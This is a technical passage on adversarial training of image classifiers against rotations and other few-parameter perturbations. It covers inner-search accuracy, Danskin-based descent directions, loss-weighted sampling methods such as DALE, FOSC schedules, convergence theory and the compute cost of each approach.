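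A tree search that finds no failure gives no such limit, because its runs aren't independent draws from a known distribution. In 82 of the two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Carlini and colleagues' check for image attacks also works here. The same search is run on a copy of the system with a known fault, and if it misses that fault, its failure to find one in the original is little evidence that the original is safe.

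*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that neither stress testing nor probability estimation guarantees safety, because these methods don't necessarily cover every scenario. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but engineers often have to simplify the model of a large system first. The results of all three methods also depend on the simulated world. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay and sensors had no noise, so even a proof there would not rule out a near collision caused by a slow pilot or a wrong altitude reading.

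## How much search makes training reliable

Engineers can test a finished collision avoidance system with millions of simulated runs, but a training loop has to search again after every weight update, so it can make only a few queries each time. It therefore usually trains on a perturbation that is less damaging than the worst one, or on one of several that are about equally bad. Danskin's theorem doesn't guarantee that the update lowers the worst-case loss in either case.

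### Updates at the wrong peak

In the invented rotation example, gradient ascent stopped at −10°, where the loss was 0.6, and missed the peak of 2.5 at 18°. Mądry and colleagues give a reason to train on such local maxima anyway. If the attack could use only angles near −10°, then −10° would be the true maximizer, and a small training step at that angle would lower the worst-case loss over that smaller set. The argument doesn't cover 18°. The same weights process the image at every angle, so the step may lower or raise the loss there.

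Missing the peak can also weaken the update. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong class. That probability is 92% where the loss is 2.5, 45% where it is 0.6 and 10% where it is 0.1. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes the extreme case, in which the gradient at the wrong point is zero and training stalls.

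*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that training on inexact maximizers seems to give good robustness in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training. That observation concerns pixel-norm balls, where Mądry and colleagues found many loss peaks of nearly equal height. It is less reassuring for rotations, where a missed peak can be much higher than the one the search found.

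### Several equally bad perturbations

An exact search can also lead to a harmful update if several perturbations share the highest loss. Suppose a model has two weights, both now zero, and its losses on one image at two angles are

$$L(-20^\circ) = 1 + w_1 + 3w_2, \qquad L(20^\circ) = 1 + w_1 - 3w_2$$

The losses at −20° and 20° are both 1. If the search returns −20°, the gradient is (1, 3), and a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.3). The loss at −20° falls to 0, but the loss at 20° rises to 1.8. With a learning rate of 0.01, the worst-case loss still rises, to 1.08. The average of the gradients at the two angles is (1, 0), and a step against it with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers both losses to 0.9.

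Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that the gradient at an exact maximizer can raise the worst-case loss at any learning rate. This refutes the corollary in which Mądry and colleagues had said that any maximizer gives a direction of improvement. Danskin's theorem itself is correct. It gives the slope of the worst-case loss in a direction v as

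$$\max_{\delta^* \in \Delta^*} \big\langle v,\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta, T(x,\delta^*), y) \big\rangle$$

where Δ\* contains all the maximizers. A direction therefore helps only if it lowers the loss at every one of them.

Volkan Cevher's talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a counterexample with a single weight θ. The loss is θδ, and δ can be anything from −1 to 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so they all tie for the worst case. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update makes θ negative. The worst case is then δ = −1, which gives a loss above zero. This disproves the corollary, but θ = 0 was already the best weight, so no update could have helped. In the example with two weights, a better update exists, but the single gradient does not give it.

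Exact ties are probably rare in real training, but near ties seem common. Cevher reports that searches from different starting points ended at clearly different perturbations with similarly high losses. When there is a near tie, a learning rate that is too large can raise the worst-case loss. If the loss at −20° starts at 1.01 instead of 1, a learning rate of 0.01 raises the worst-case loss to 1.08, while a rate of 0.001 lowers it slightly.

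The search can also return the slightly lower peak. If it returns 20° in this example, the update raises the loss at −20° at any learning rate, even though the loss at 20° is within 0.01 of the maximum.

To correct the flaw in the corollary, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi computes the gradient at several adversarial examples of one input and looks for the weighted combination that gives the steepest descent. Early in training on CIFAR10, DDi raised robustness faster than ordinary adversarial training in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values. But ordinary adversarial training still did better in the networks most people train, which have batch normalization and kinked activations, and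 Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

### Weighting perturbations by their loss

Liu and colleagues avoid choosing a single maximizer by replacing the maximum with a smooth average:

$$\mu \log \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[e^{L(\theta, T(x,\delta), y)/\mu}\Big]$$

The gradient of the smoothed maximum is a weighted average of the gradients at all the perturbations, with weights proportional to e^(L/μ). In the near tie, μ = 0.1 gives weights of 52% and 48%, and a small step lowers both losses. For a finite set of perturbations, such as a grid, a program can compute this average exactly. With N perturbations, the smoothed maximum is at most μ log N below the highest loss. For 775 grid points, that is 0.67 at μ = 0.1 and 0.07 at μ = 0.01. A smaller μ follows the maximum more closely but makes the gradient change more abruptly, so the learning rate must also be smaller.

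Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, also train on a distribution of perturbations. They begin with a constrained problem, which asks for the most robust model whose ordinary loss stays below a limit ρ:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \le \rho$$

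They then prove that one can replace the inner maximum with an average over perturbations drawn from the best distribution. That distribution gives no weight to perturbations whose loss is below a cutoff, and more weight the further the loss is above it. The cutoff is hard to find, so their algorithm, DALE, uses the simplest version, in which a perturbation's probability is proportional to its loss.

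If an image has a loss of 2.5 on 1% of the perturbation set and 0.1 on the rest, this rule draws from the bad region 20% of the time. The average loss over its draws is 0.58, far below the maximum. Raising the cutoff would bring the average closer to 2.5, but the sampler would then face the original search problem, because it would have to find the bad region nearly every time.

DALE draws its samples with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with added noise:

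$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta + \eta\,\nabla_\delta \log L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \sqrt{2\eta\kappa}\;\xi\Big]$$

Here η is the step size, ξ is random noise, κ sets the amount of noise, and Π moves the result back into the perturbation set. During training, DALE also raises the weight of the ordinary loss while that loss is above ρ and lowers it otherwise. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with pixel-norm perturbations.

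| Training | Unchanged images | 20-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, fixed weight of 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Robey and colleagues conclude that the strong results depend on adjusting the weight. The highest robust accuracies did require this, but the model trained with a fixed weight beat DALE with ρ = 0.5 on both measures. None of these models combines the constraint with ordinary gradient ascent, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the sampling contributed. A 20-step gradient attack is also a weak basis for ranking models only two or three points apart.

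*Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) applies the same idea to image edits, without using gradients. Its sampler starts from a random edit and proposes another. It always accepts the new edit if the loss is higher. Otherwise, it accepts with probability equal to the ratio of the new loss to the old. The paper uses only two proposals per image, which take three forward passes. With so few steps, the sampler finds rare failures about as often as three uniform draws. In the example with a 1% bad region, it would reach the region 2.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for worst-of-3 and 20% for exact sampling.

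Hounie and colleagues' method improved ordinary accuracy on CIFAR10, where a small Wide-ResNet reached 97.05%, compared with 96.32% for TrivialAugment, which picks edits at random. On SVHN, the method did slightly worse than TrivialAugment. Hounie and colleagues also replaced their loss-weighted sampler with uniform draws while keeping the constraint, and test error rose on both CIFAR datasets. This comparison isolates the benefit of weighting by loss, but they did not measure worst-case accuracy.

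### Measuring the search and strengthening it over time

*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced FOSC, the measure that Li and colleagues later used to detect gradient masking. FOSC takes almost no extra computation, because the attack already has the gradient. Wang and colleagues sorted attacked CIFAR10 images by FOSC and found that accuracy fell steadily as FOSC approached zero.

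They also found that thorough searches early in training can do harm. When they used a single-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs and a ten-step attack afterwards, the final model was more robust than with ten steps throughout. They therefore set a FOSC limit that falls during training. At epoch t, the search on an image stops once its FOSC is below

$$c_t = \max(0.5 - 0.005\,t,\; 0)$$

so the searches are loose at first and run their full ten steps from epoch 100. The table compares this with ten steps throughout and with an earlier curriculum that simply adds steps over time. The last column is a 30-step attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss.

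| Training | Unchanged images | 20-step attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps throughout | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Rising number of steps | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Falling FOSC limit | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |

Both schedules raised accuracy on unchanged images by about six points. Only the FOSC schedule improved robustness under both attacks, and its gain under the Carlini–Wagner attack was less than a point. More search late in training doesn't always help. When each step was long enough to cross the pixel-norm ball, taking 40 steps instead of 10 made little difference.

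Wang and colleagues prove that, as training continues, the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss falls to at most

$$\frac{2\,\ell^2 c}{m}$$

where c is the FOSC level of the searches, ℓ limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the perturbation, and m measures how sharply the loss curves downwards. Halving c halves this limit. But the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave over the perturbation set, which means that it has a single peak and no flat regions. Rotations violate both conditions, so for them the theorem doesn't turn a good FOSC score into a reliable update.

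### How far newer theory fits deep networks

Liu and colleagues' 2025 analysis comes closer to the problem of few-parameter perturbations, because it doesn't assume a single peak. Their algorithm converges to a point where no small change to the weights lowers the worst-case loss to first order, though the worst-case loss there may still be high. The theorem requires the loss to vary smoothly with the weights, which rules out kinked activations. It also requires a sufficiently accurate estimate of the weighted average. The estimate can be exact when the average is over a grid, but a few random draws can miss a narrow peak. The number of samples needed also grows roughly with the sixth power of the required precision, so halving the allowed error could take 64 times as many.

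Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove a stronger result for games between two neural networks. Alternating gradient steps bring the networks to an approximate equilibrium, where neither can improve its objective much by changing only its own weights. The proof requires two-layer networks with smooth activations and an objective with a hidden convex structure. The required width grows with n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input size. For CIFAR10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, that ratio is about 40 billion hidden units, leaving out the theorem's other factors. They also prove convergence for attacks that search over inputs, but only for networks with random weights, not trained ones.

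Convergence can fail even in simple cases. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear classifier and an attacker that take turns responding fully to each other. It proves that this process may never settle, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. The same can happen with the loss θδ if θ must also stay between −1 and 1. When δ = 1, the best θ is −1. The worst δ is then −1, which makes the best θ 1, and the cycle repeats without ever reaching θ = 0. Ordinary training takes only a short step before searching again, which makes these swings less likely, but training for a long time on stored perturbations brings it closer to this cycle.

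None of these results shows how many draws or gradient steps are enough for a deep network. The choice depends on measurements and on how much compute the search takes.

### The cost per training example

If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute and a backward pass takes 2, an ordinary training step takes 3 units per example. Worst-of-10 needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, or 12 units. Five-step gradient ascent needs a forward and a backward pass for each ascent step, plus one more of each to update the weights, or 18 units.

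| Inner solver | Forward passes | Backward passes | Units | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Five-step gradient ascent | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 775-point grid | 775 | 1 | 777 | 259 |

These figures are approximate. Engstrom and colleagues put worst-of-10 at about six times standard training, which fits the model better if a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Gradient ascent drops to about 13 units if the attack's backward passes skip the gradients for the weights. Yang and colleagues found that twenty draws took about as long as five-step gradient ascent; the model's estimates are 22 and 18 units, respectively.

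The model also leaves out the compute needed to apply the transform. This hardly matters for a rotation, but if rendering a viewpoint takes as much compute as ten forward passes, random augmentation takes the equivalent of 13 forward passes and worst-of-10 takes 112, or 8.6 times as much.

Averaging the gradients of the two worst draws, a simple version of DDi, would increase the computation for worst-of-10 from 12 units to 14. For images with two separate bands of bad angles, this may be a better use of the extra computation than two more draws.

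### Ways to save computation

The search can reuse the last epoch's worst parameters by storing them and adding them as an eleventh candidate, which takes one more unit of compute. Ten fresh draws find a rare failure only occasionally, but a stored setting lets the model train on it again until the loss there falls. The program has to adjust the setting when other augmentation changes the image. For example, a stored rotation of 12° becomes −12° when the image is mirrored. The measured evidence for reuse is weak. With ten forward passes, Barbany Mayor's search with a memory did no better than worst-of-10. VIAT's stored viewpoints cut the number of renders about 26-fold, but this meant searching against outdated models.

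**Searching only some inputs.** If 30% of the images get worst-of-10 and the rest get one random transform, the average computation is 5.7 units, less than half that of a full search. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2023) takes a related approach. It attributes the slowness of adversarial training to constructing adversarial examples for the entire training set, and instead selects a coreset, a small subset that stands in for all the data. There seem to be no measurements of this approach for rotations or other few-parameter changes. An image may look safe only because a weak search missed its failures, so the selection should change regularly and include some images at random.

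**Screening with a smaller model.** Suppose running a small model takes a tenth of the compute of running the main model, and count one run of the main model as one unit. The small model could rank 100 random settings for 10 units, and the main model could then try the worst five and train on one of them for another 7. That makes 17 units, compared with 102 for worst-of-100 on the main model alone. This works only if the two models fail on the same settings. ViewFool's viewpoints transferred better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 than to a transformer, which suggests that screening could work between similar networks, but AdvSim's scenarios transferred poorly between planners. I found no published test of screening inside robust training with few-parameter changes.

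The search budget could also be raised late in training. Random augmentation for 60 epochs followed by worst-of-20 for 40 would average 10.6 units, slightly less than worst-of-10 throughout. Wang and colleagues' experiments support starting with weak searches, but they used gradient ascent on pixels and compared accuracy, not training time. It is an open question whether a late increase in random draws works as well for rotations.

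### Checking the search during training

With few parameters, one can measure the quality of the inner search directly instead of relying on FOSC. At the end of an epoch, this check runs the full 775-point grid and the training solver on the same 100 training images. It compares the highest losses they find and counts the images for which only the grid finds a perturbation that causes a misclassification. On CIFAR10, the check takes about 78,000 units, while an epoch of worst-of-10 training takes 600,000. Checking every tenth epoch would add little more than 1% to the training compute.

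If the grid keeps finding many failures that the solver misses, the solver needs more draws or a different method. If their results mostly agree, more draws are unlikely to help with failures the grid can detect. The grid can also miss failures between its points, so an occasional finer grid or a few thousand random draws on the same images would make the check stronger.
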